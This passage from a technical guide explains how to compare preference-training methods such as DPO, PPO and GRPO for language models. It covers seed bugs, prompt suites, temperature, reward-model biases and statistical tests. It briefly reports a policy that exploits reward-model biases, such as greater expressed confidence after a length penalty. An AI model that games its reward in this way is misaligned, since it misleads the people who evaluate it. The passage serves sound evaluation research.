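In a separate experiment, Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants of it on models with 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. None of the variants scored significantly higher than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points. ORPO had the highest average, 53.9%, but its p-value was 0.013, and Li required a p-value below 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons.

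This is good evidence that most changes to the DPO loss make no large difference here, at least with default settings, but it does not show that the variants are equal. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. That can't be right under such a strict threshold, since ORPO's lead of 4.1 points did not pass it.

#### The bug that hid seed variance

Li discovered after the first runs that changing the random seed had no effect on SFT and the preference methods. PyTorch's DistributedSampler set the order of the training data, and it uses seed 0 unless the program gives it another. The framework never passed it a seed, so runs with different seeds processed the same data in the same order. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, for example, scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

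After fixing the bug, Li repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original result, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. The averages of SFT, IPO and KTO changed by less than 0.6 points. The order of the five methods did not change. The original results appeared to have no random variation, yet those for DPO and SimPO were two to five points above the new averages. This check did not include the 7-billion-parameter runs, so the apparent agreement between their seeds can't be used to judge their reliability.

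The bug also affects the experiment with DPO variants. Twelve of the 20 variants had identical final losses for all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in accuracy that Li reports for every variant. A researcher can catch such a bug early by training briefly with two seeds and checking that the losses differ.

#### How strong is the claim about scale?

Li trained all the weights of the models up to 3 billion parameters but used LoRA for the 7-billion-parameter ones, so LoRA rather than size could explain the change in ranking. To test this, Li also trained 3-billion-parameter models with LoRA. SFT scored 18.0% with LoRA and 18.4% without it, DPO scored 16.0% and 14.4%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. Li infers that LoRA makes little difference and that scale explains the change.

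The 3-billion-parameter model is poorly suited to this test because its strict scores mostly reflect answer format. Before training, it scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching. In the original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score even further. If LoRA affected mathematical ability at this size, the effect could easily be absent from the strict scores. A 7-billion-parameter run with all weights trained would have tested this directly, but Li did not have one.

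Answer format also explains much of the change in ranking at 7 billion parameters. With flexible matching, DPO leads with 85.0% and SimPO falls to fourth of five, less than a point above SFT. SFT's gain of only 0.6 points under strict matching may mean that the shared learning rate, which Li did not tune separately for LoRA, was too low for it. The results show that a ranking from one model size and one way of marking answers may not hold if either changes, but they don't establish that scale caused the change here.

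## Building the prompt suite and scoring the responses

Once each method has a chosen checkpoint, the researcher collects prompts, generates responses, scores them and summarises the scores. Choices at each step can change the ranking, so the researcher should write them down before generating any responses.

### Choosing and freezing the prompts

The prompts should resemble the requests the model will receive in use. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to test reward models, but their procedure also suits a comparison of policies. About 70% of their prompts were unreleased queries that people had sent to chatbots. They sorted the queries with quality and topic classifiers, then inspected them by hand. The last round of checks cut the set from about 3,000 prompts to 1,865.

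Sorting prompts by type lets the researcher control the mix and report each type separately. Suppose safety questions make up 2% of real use, but the suite has 200 of them among 1,000 prompts so that their average score is precise. A plain average over the suite then gives safety ten times the weight it has in real use. The researcher can correct this by averaging the scores within each type, then weighting those averages by each type's share of real use.

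The next step is to remove prompts that also appear in the SFT, preference, reward model or policy-training data, or among the validation prompts, because overlap can favour some methods over others. If 100 of the suite's prompts were also in the PPO and GRPO training set, those policies would already have been trained on them, while the DPO policy might not have been. Overlap with the scorer's training data matters too. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) used 500 prompts that neither its policies nor its reward model had trained on.

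It is hard to verify whether prompts were in the training data of a scorer that someone else trained. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) lists 21 reward models and judges. For 16 of them, the documentation does not state whether the training data included HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses. Prompts written after the scorer's release are the safest choice.

Exact matching misses many overlaps. HelpSteer2's 519 validation prompts contain 511 different opening messages, or 509 if capitalization and spacing are ignored. Searching for shared word sequences finds lightly edited copies, and comparing text embeddings finds paraphrases. The researcher then fixes the list of prompts before scoring, because removing awkward prompts after seeing the scores would let the results influence the test.

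### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

A suite that combines prompts from the training data's source with prompts from elsewhere can measure both how well a method learned its task and how well that learning transfers. Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO and PPO policies to summarise Reddit posts and compared their summaries with human-written ones. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. DPO's lead grew from four points to ten, which a single average over both sets would have hidden. The drop in both win rates is harder to interpret, because the human-written news summaries may be harder to beat.

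In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods. The resulting models had similar factual accuracy on prompts from the training source, but those trained with DPO or KTO were more accurate than the others on prompts from new sources.

Prompts that differ from a model's training data may also differ from the scorer's, which makes its scores less reliable. A poor result on these prompts is stronger evidence if a second scorer also gives low scores.

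### Generating the responses

Each policy should receive prompts in the chat template it was trained with. The template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's answer, and a wrong one can make a good policy look broken. Policies that start from the same checkpoint normally share a template. The policies should also receive the same system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Before scoring, the researcher removes the policy's markers and puts the plain text into the reward model's template.

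#### Temperature

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. If a model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, it samples that token with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If one token is four times as probable as another at $T=1$, it is 16 times as probable at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding and sampling can rank the same models differently. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured win rates against a fixed baseline on Arena-Hard, first with greedy decoding and then as the average of 16 sampled runs at $T=1$.

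| Model | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5 | 18.4 |

The two models are practically tied under greedy decoding, but Llama leads by 2.3 points with sampling. The effect of the decoding method also depends on the prompts. Most models did better with greedy decoding on Arena-Hard, where more than half the prompts involve coding, and better with sampling on AlpacaEval 2, where half are requests for information.

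Fine-tuning can change how sensitive a model is to temperature. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers per mathematics problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Higher temperatures made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model less accurate on easy problems before GRPO, but temperature made little difference afterward. GRPO's measured gain on those problems is therefore larger at high temperatures.

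Studies disagree about how sampling temperature affects PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO did best with greedy decoding and could fall to the level of the base model at high temperatures, while DPO was much more stable. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compared policies on the same summarisation task and found that PPO did worse as the temperature fell, while DPO improved. It suggests that PPO does worse at lower temperatures because it was trained on responses sampled at $T=1$. That can't be the whole explanation, since PPO normally samples at or near this temperature during training. The two studies used different policies and implementations, so neither pattern is safe to assume for a new comparison.

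Temperature can reverse the result of a comparison between two closely related algorithms. *GOPO* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that uses the ranking of rewards instead of their values. In one setting, a fifth of the way through training, the variant won 57% of comparisons at $T=0.1$ but 47% at $T=0.9$. The win rates vary by several points between neighbouring checkpoints, so some of this reversal may be noise.

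The main results should use the deployment temperature, with a second temperature as a check. $T=1$ is a good choice for one of the two because it samples from the distribution used in the training objective and the KL divergence. If the researcher tunes the temperature separately for each policy, they should do so on validation prompts and try the same temperatures for every policy.

#### Samples per prompt

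One response per prompt is enough with greedy decoding, but a single sampled response can score unusually high or low. In 16 sampled runs on AlpacaEval 2, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's best and worst win rates differed by 8.6 points. Four responses per prompt are practical in most comparisons, since four policies and 1,000 prompts then require 16,000 scores. The researcher should sample the same number of responses from every policy and average each policy's scores on a prompt. Keeping only the highest score would turn the test into best-of-$n$.

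#### Truncated, empty and unscored responses

A limit on response length hurts policies that write long answers. If the limit is 512 tokens and PPO often writes 600, many of its answers stop mid-sentence, and the reward model scores the fragments. The limit should be high enough that few responses reach it, and the results should include the share that do for each policy. The reward model also has an input limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut inputs to their reward models at 4,096 tokens, so any later text could not affect the score.

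An empty response is a failure by the policy, so excluding it would inflate the policy's results. Empty text is rare in reward model training data, so the reward model may give it an arbitrary score. One reasonable rule is to give an empty response the lowest score that any SFT response received on that prompt, count it as a loss in win rates, and report how often empty responses occurred.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked Claude Haiku 5.5 for ten one-digit ratings of each response and averaged the usable ones. About 1.4% of the scorer's outputs contained no usable digit. If any response to a prompt had no usable ratings, they dropped that prompt from the selection analysis for every policy, which keeps the comparison fair by not counting scorer failures against any policy.

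### Why every policy must answer the same prompts

As noted earlier, Bradley–Terry training does not fix the constant $c(x)$ that a reward model adds to all its scores for prompt $x$. Suppose policy $A$ answers the prompts in set $X_A$ and policy $B$ those in $X_B$. If $\bar r$ is a policy's average score without the constants, the measured difference is

$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=\big[\bar r_A-\bar r_B\big]+\big[\bar c(X_A)-\bar c(X_B)\big].$$

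The second bracket is zero when both policies answer the same prompts. If each policy instead answers its own random set of 500 prompts, and the constants have a standard deviation of 3, the bracket has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2/500}$, or about 0.19, which can exceed the real difference between two good methods.

These constants seem to be large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. It was 34% to 64% for six reward models on HelpSteer2, and about zero for human ratings of the same responses. Three of the six models had trained on absolute ratings, which should discourage arbitrary constants but does not remove the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes training on comparisons between responses to different prompts,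 which would fix the constants relative to one another, but most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

#### Centring and scaling on the SFT policy

To centre the scores, the researcher draws several extra SFT responses to each prompt (eight, for example) and subtracts their average score $\mu_x$ from every policy's score on that prompt. This puts the SFT policy's average near zero and makes scores on different prompts easier to compare, without changing the differences between policies' averages. The extra responses should be separate from those used to evaluate the SFT policy, so that no response's score is included in its own baseline.

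Centring can also remove real information. On HelpSteer, an older dataset in which human ratings do differ between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses across all prompts. Centring the scores lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This loss matters when choosing training data, but not when comparing average scores on the same prompts, because the subtraction cancels out. The size of the loss depended on which model wrote the reference responses, so the researcher should freeze those responses along with the suite.

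Scaling divides the centred scores by a standard deviation, which makes results from different scorers easier to read side by side. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) standardises each prompt's scores with the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$ of the base model's responses:

$$z(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_x}{s_x}.$$

*DARC* (2026) uses the same formula but calculates $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ from all the candidate responses. With this method, adding a fifth policy to a comparison would change the scaled scores of the first four. Calculating $\mu_x$ and $s_x$ from only the SFT responses avoids this.

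Dividing by each prompt's own $s_x$ magnifies small differences on prompts where responses score nearly the same, as GRPO's standardisation does. A difference of 0.1 becomes 2 when $s_x$ is 0.05, while a difference of 1 becomes 0.5 when $s_x$ is 2. It is safer to divide every score by the same number, the square root of the average of $s_x^2$ over the suite.

The standard deviation of all SFT scores is a worse choice because it includes the arbitrary constants. In *Poolwise*, the between-prompt share of variance ranged from 34% to 64% across scorers. The same improvement of one within-prompt standard deviation would appear as 0.81 units for the scorer with the lowest share and 0.60 for the scorer with the highest.

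### Mean reward, win rate and the worst responses

Suppose a new policy scores 0.1 points higher than the SFT policy on 90% of prompts and 2 points lower on the other 10%. The new policy is better by win rate but worse by mean score.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean gain | −0.11 |
| Median gain | +0.10 |
| Win rate, counting the higher score as a win | 90% |
| Win rate implied by the Bradley–Terry formula | 48% |
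| 5th percentile of the gains | −2.0 |

The 90% win rate gives a lead of 0.1 the same weight as a loss of 2. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a lead of 0.1 to a predicted preference of 52% and a loss of 2 to 12%. The average over the suite is 48%, so the formula predicts that people would slightly prefer the SFT policy.

Mean reward reflects the size of each gain, but a few extreme scores can dominate it, including scores that are extreme only because of reward model error. A win rate limits the influence of any single prompt, and rescaling one prompt's scores can't change it. When the mean and the win rate disagree, as here, the researcher should read the responses with the largest losses. The mean is the better guide if those responses contain dangerous advice or needless refusals, while the win rate is better if they are good answers that the reward model scored too low.

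Lower percentiles show how bad the worst responses are. The researcher should calculate them from score differences or centred scores, because a low raw score may only reflect the prompt's low constant. Using the same prompts for every policy does not solve this, because the constants cancel when means are subtracted but not when percentiles are.

The opponent in a win rate should be about as capable as the policies being compared. All the policies in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* had low win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, which made them hard to tell apart, so the paper used the SFT policy's responses as the opponent instead. Readers also need to check how a paper defines its score. *ODIN* reports a "win score" of 50 plus 100 times the difference between the shares of wins and losses, so a policy that wins 80% of comparisons and loses 10% gets 120.

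### Checking for length effects

*ODIN* attributes reward models' bias towards long answers largely to human raters, who tend to prefer them. Developers have recently tried to correct this bias, and some have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words on average). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

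A simple correlation between length and score mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Only the within-prompt correlation matters when comparing policies on the same prompts. On RewardBench 2, the simple correlation was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer models. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt from AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

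Length is one of several stylistic features that can mislead a reward model. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of responses selected because style conflicted with people's choices. The models agreed with people on 20% to 51% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Because the pairs were chosen to be difficult, these figures do not measure the models' accuracy on ordinary responses.

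#### Plotting and adjusting

*ODIN* plots each policy's score against its average response length, with one point for every training configuration, and compares each method's best score at each length. This requires no assumption about how length affects the score, but it works only where the methods' lengths overlap. If every PPO policy writes 400 tokens or more and every DPO policy writes fewer than 300, the plot can't show which method is better at equal length.

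The alternative is a statistical adjustment. Using several SFT responses per prompt, the researcher estimates how much the score rises with length among answers to the same prompt. With this slope $b$, the adjusted score is

$$r_{\text{adj}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-b\,\big(L(y)-\bar L_x\big),$$

where $L(y)$ is the response's length and $\bar L_x$ is the average length of the SFT responses. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. PPO gains 0.9 over SFT with answers 250 tokens longer, and DPO gains 0.6 with answers 50 tokens longer. The adjusted gains are 0.4 for PPO and 0.5 for DPO, so DPO moves ahead.

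This adjustment may be wrong. If the SFT policy's longer answers score higher because they explain more, $b$ includes a real improvement, and the adjustment penalises PPO's answers for useful detail. The slope may also not hold for answers much longer than any the SFT policy wrote. If the reward model gives longer answers lower scores, $b$ is negative and the adjustment raises the scores of long answers. The researcher should report both raw and adjusted scores. If the two sets of scores rank the policies differently, the ranking depends on how much of the extra length is useful, which people can judge by reading a sample.

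Removing the effect of length can also leave other biases in place. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. These last two changes appeared across four random seeds and did not occur without the penalty. Adjusting scores after training can't alter a policy's behaviour, as this change to the training reward did, but the experiment shows that a policy can produce responses of acceptable length while exploiting another bias.

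Counting a few other features makes this easier to notice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. If one policy uses five times as much bold text as the others, its reward deserves a closer look.

### Checking for repetition and collapse

Mean reward does not measure variety, so a policy that gives the same excellent answer 16 times can score as well as one that gives 16 different ones. The researcher should check for repetition within a response, similarity between responses to the same prompt, and stock phrases that recur across prompts.

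A simple measure of repetition within a response is the share of four-token sequences that repeat an earlier one. A 300-token response contains 297 such sequences. If only 99 are distinct, the share is 67%, and the response is probably looping. To detect stock phrases, the researcher can count how many responses to different prompts begin with the same ten words. This count would have exposed the creative-writing policy described earlier, which began 94% of its stories with the same line.

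Measuring the similarity between responses to one prompt requires several samples at a temperature above zero. Janiak and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt and measured variety in three ways. One counted distinct word sequences, corrected for length because longer texts repeat more. Another compared the responses' embeddings, and the third used a language model to estimate whether one response implied another. The average of the three was similar for all methods. On the embedding measure alone, preference training generally reduced variety compared with SFT, so it is better to report the measures separately.

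Diversity figures are useful only alongside scores for the same responses, reported separately for each type of prompt. A factual question may have only one good answer, while a request for story ideas has many, so less variety isn't always worse. High variety can also be a sign of incoherent text. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a DPO policy's responses were nearly always incoherent at temperatures above 1.5.

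## Deciding whether a difference in scores is real

In the invented four-policy example, the held-out scorer gave SFT an average of 0, DPO 0.55, PPO 0.60 and GRPO 0.45. Other prompts or a second training run would have produced somewhat different averages. Whether PPO's lead over GRPO is real depends on how much the averages would change if someone repeated the experiment, and on which parts they repeated.

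| Source of variation | What a repeat would change | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The requests in the suite | More prompts, paired differences |
| Sampled responses | Each policy's answer to a given prompt | Several responses per prompt |
| Training seed | The order of the data, the responses sampled in training, the starting values of any new weights | More training runs |
| Scorer | The verdict on a given response, if the scorer samples its verdicts | Repeated calls, a more accurate scorer |

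A conventional reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring does nothing about its errors.

### Paired differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. The *standard error* of an average is the standard deviation it would have across many such samples. For a difference between two policies, $A$ and $B$, that answer the same $n$ prompts, it is

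$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_As_B}{n}},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two policies' scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across prompts. In practice, the researcher subtracts one policy's score from the other's on every prompt and computes the standard error of those differences.

Suppose the suite has 500 prompts, every policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1, and any two policies' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{1/500}$, or 0.045. Ignoring the correlation would give $\sqrt{2/500}$, or 0.063, and matching the paired precision without pairing would take 1,000 prompts. Pairing removes the variation between prompts, and a correlation of 0.5 is plausible because much of the variation in reward model scores is of this kind.

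A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. PPO's lead over GRPO is therefore 0.15 ± 0.09, or 0.06 to 0.24, which excludes zero. Its lead over DPO is 0.05 ± 0.09, or −0.04 to 0.14. This interval includes zero, so the comparison is unresolved, but that doesn't mean the two are equal, because the interval also includes leads almost as large as the estimated lead over GRPO.

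The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. If the suite contains several turns from one conversation, or one question in ten languages, the researcher should treat each group as a unit and compute a clustered standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

### Several responses per prompt

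When a policy answers each prompt several times, the researcher should average its scores within each prompt before computing the standard error. Four responses to each of 500 prompts are not 2,000 independent observations, because a prompt's difficulty affects all four of its responses.

Miller's sample-size formula separates the two kinds of variation:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

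$\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the policies' expected scores. $\sigma^2$ is the variance in score between one policy's responses to the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of responses it gives to each prompt. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84.

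With one response per prompt, the paired variance in the example is 1, so detecting PPO's lead of 0.05 over DPO takes $7.84/0.05^2$, or about 3,100 prompts. If half of that variance comes from the sampling of responses, extra responses help as follows:

| Responses per prompt | Standard error with 500 prompts | Prompts needed to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 2,000 |
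| 16 | 0.033 | 1,700 |

Treating the four responses to each prompt as independent would give a standard error of 0.022, which is far too small. The table also shows that, when new prompts are available, adding them is better than sampling more responses per prompt. Each policy would have to generate about 8,000 responses with four per prompt, but only 3,100 with one per prompt.

Sampling more responses per prompt helps more when there are few prompts. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across runs that differed only in the sampling seed. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

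Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling answers usually contributed more to the paired error than choosing questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can typically detect a gap of 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the relative contributions of the two sources of error may differ for reward model scores.

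Lowering the temperature is a poor way to get the same benefit. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies uniformly across questions between 0 and 1. The variance of a single sampled score is 1/4, and averaging repeated samples for each question can lower it by up to 1/6, to 1/12. With greedy decoding the variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now between questions, so averaging can't reduce it.

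### Six comparisons at once

Four policies make six pairs. If all four were equally good and the researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 20%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps that chance at or below 5%. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two policies were equally good, and with six tests it must be below 0.0083 for a difference to count as significant.

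| Pair | Difference | p-value | Below 0.0083? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trained policy and SFT | 0.45 to 0.60 | Below 0.0001 | Yes |
| PPO and GRPO | 0.15 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| DPO and GRPO | 0.10 | 0.025 | No |
| PPO and DPO | 0.05 | 0.26 | No |

DPO's lead over GRPO would be significant if it were the only planned test, but it is not significant after correcting for six tests. The difference between PPO and GRPO is significant only with the paired standard error. The unpaired standard error would give a p-value of 0.018, which is too high after the same correction.

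The number of tests should include every comparison the researcher would have reported if it had come out well. Using two scorers and three types of prompt turns six tests into 36 and lowers the significance threshold to 0.0014. A researcher who cares mainly about one pair can name it before scoring, test it at 5%, and treat the other pairs as exploratory.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. The researcher draws 500 prompts at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the difference on that sample, repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and take the range of the middle 95% of the results. Each draw must keep all the policies' responses to a prompt together, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

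Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula gives nearly the same interval. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, 5th percentiles and length-adjusted scores, which have no simple formula. For a length-adjusted score, each repetition should re-estimate the length slope so that the interval includes the slope's uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired, clustered and bootstrap analysis and for multiple-test corrections.

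A bootstrap also shows how stable a ranking is. In the example, PPO would finish ahead of DPO in about 87% of the repetitions, which a ranking alone would not show.

### One trained model or the algorithm

Everything so far concerns four particular sets of weights. A claim about PPO and GRPO as algorithms also has to allow for the training seed, which fixes the random choices made during a run. If a policy's average score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between one PPO run and one GRPO run has a standard error of

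$$\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.045^2}\approx0.15.$$

The observed lead of 0.15 is only one standard error. The researcher can say that this PPO model beats this GRPO model on the held-out scorer, but not that PPO beats GRPO. With these numbers, about 55% of pairs of PPO runs would differ significantly from each other in the prompt-level test. Wang found this problem on one question-answering test, where models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than chance would produce.

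More runs reduce the seed part of the error but leave most of the prompt part:

| Runs per algorithm | Standard error | 95% interval | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | ±0.29 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.09 | ±0.18 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.06 | ±0.12 | 0.18 |

Three seeds would be enough to confirm that all three methods beat SFT, but not to show whether PPO or GRPO is better. The table's estimates are optimistic because they assume the seed standard deviation is known. Estimating it from the six runs widens the three-seed interval to roughly ±0.25. An 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.15 takes about 23 runs per algorithm with 500 prompts but nine with 2,000, so adding prompts can take much less compute than adding training runs.

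*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) set out this kind of calculation for deep reinforcement learning before it became common in language-model training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning on language models, where accuracy varied between seeds by about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes nearly 100. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run instead, because it doesn't measure the variation between seeds.

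#### Measured seed variation

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, using the same SFT recipe with three seeds. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting from single runs. The low score looks more like an occasional failed run than ordinary scatter, which makes the standard deviation a poor summary. Three runs are also too few to estimate it precisely. Their estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

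Seed variation can also differ between methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five fine-tuning paths with three seeds each, and found that DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. The paper suggests that GRPO may add randomness by sampling responses during training. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation ranged from 0.2 points for IPO to 1.8 for SimPO. An estimate of seed variation from DPO runs, which take less compute, may therefore be too low for PPO or GRPO.

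Large effects can still be clear with few seeds. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new method with DAPO, a GRPO variant, on a 9-billion-parameter model. The gains for three seeds were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. They average 3.15 points, with a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 from a paired t-test. The interval excludes zero, but it is wide because with only three pairs the standard error is multiplied by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. It accounts for variation between runs on a fixed set of benchmarks, but not for the choice of benchmarks.

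Pairing by seed did not help there. The seed on which DAPO did worst was one of the new method's best, and an unpaired analysis of the same six runs gives a narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.9. Runs of two different algorithms may have little in common beyond the seed number. Pairing makes more sense when the runs share a checkpoint. For example, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) measured scores before and after DPO within each of five seeds, and the gains varied across seeds by much less than the average gain.

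### How a noisy judge shrinks win rates

When a scorer picks the better of two responses, its mistakes affect the win rate as well as the uncertainty around it. Suppose people would prefer PPO's response to SFT's on 60 of 100 prompts, and the scorer agrees with them 70% of the time whichever response is better. It correctly picks PPO on 42 of those 60 prompts and wrongly picks it on 12 of the other 40, so the measured win rate is 54% instead of 60%.

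Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. If $\theta$ is the true win rate, $q_1$ the judge's accuracy when the policy's response is better and $q_0$ its accuracy when the response is worse, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb E[\hat p]=(q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta+(1-q_0).$$

If a judge is right 70% of the time, whichever model's response is better, a true win rate of 60% is measured as $0.4\times0.6+0.3=0.54$. On 200 prompts, the 95% interval around 54% runs from 47% to 61%, so the result is indistinguishable from a tie. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from 50% takes about 200 prompts with a perfect judge and about 1,200 with this one.

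Solving the formula for $\theta$ corrects the estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This correction turns 54% back into 60%, but dividing by 0.4 also makes the interval two and a half times as wide, 43% to 77%. The researcher has to estimate the two accuracies from responses that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, it brought the average bias close to zero for six models, with intervals 18 to 27 points wide. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the same correction produced intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are useless in practice, while other estimators did much better. The correction becomes unstable as the judge's accuracy approaches chance, because the denominator approaches zero.

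It also requires the judge to have the same error rates on the labelled responses as on the responses being tested, so labelling only SFT responses isn't enough.

### Bias that remains

Statistical tests don't remove a bias built into the scorer. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when PPO's response is better but only 60% of the time when SFT's is, because it is biased toward PPO's formatting. If the two policies are evenly matched, the judge's accuracy is 70%, but PPO's measured win rate is 60% when its true win rate is 50%. With 1,200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 57% to 63%. More prompts would narrow the interval around the wrong number, and more training seeds would reproduce the error if every PPO run learned the same formatting.

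*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that, in data from Chatbot Arena, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they left out the error due to the choice of judge and instructions. For 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

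Averaging over several judges reduces this error to the extent that their biases differ. If they all give higher scores to the same formatting, they will agree and the interval will be narrow despite the shared bias. As Messing notes, checking whether a judge is correct requires ground truth from outside the evaluation.

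## Comparing policies at equal distance from the starting model

In the invented four-policy example, GRPO scored below both PPO and DPO on the held-out scorer. Suppose the researcher now measures each policy's KL divergence from the SFT policy and finds 8 nats for DPO, 15 for PPO and 30 for GRPO. GRPO's low score could come from the algorithm or from how far the policy moved, and one final checkpoint per method can't separate the two. The researcher can separate them by also scoring an earlier GRPO checkpoint whose KL divergence is close to that of PPO or DPO.

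| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, final | 8 | 0.55 |
| PPO, final | 15 | 0.60 |
| GRPO, earlier checkpoint | 15 | 0.62 |
| GRPO, final | 30 | 0.45 |

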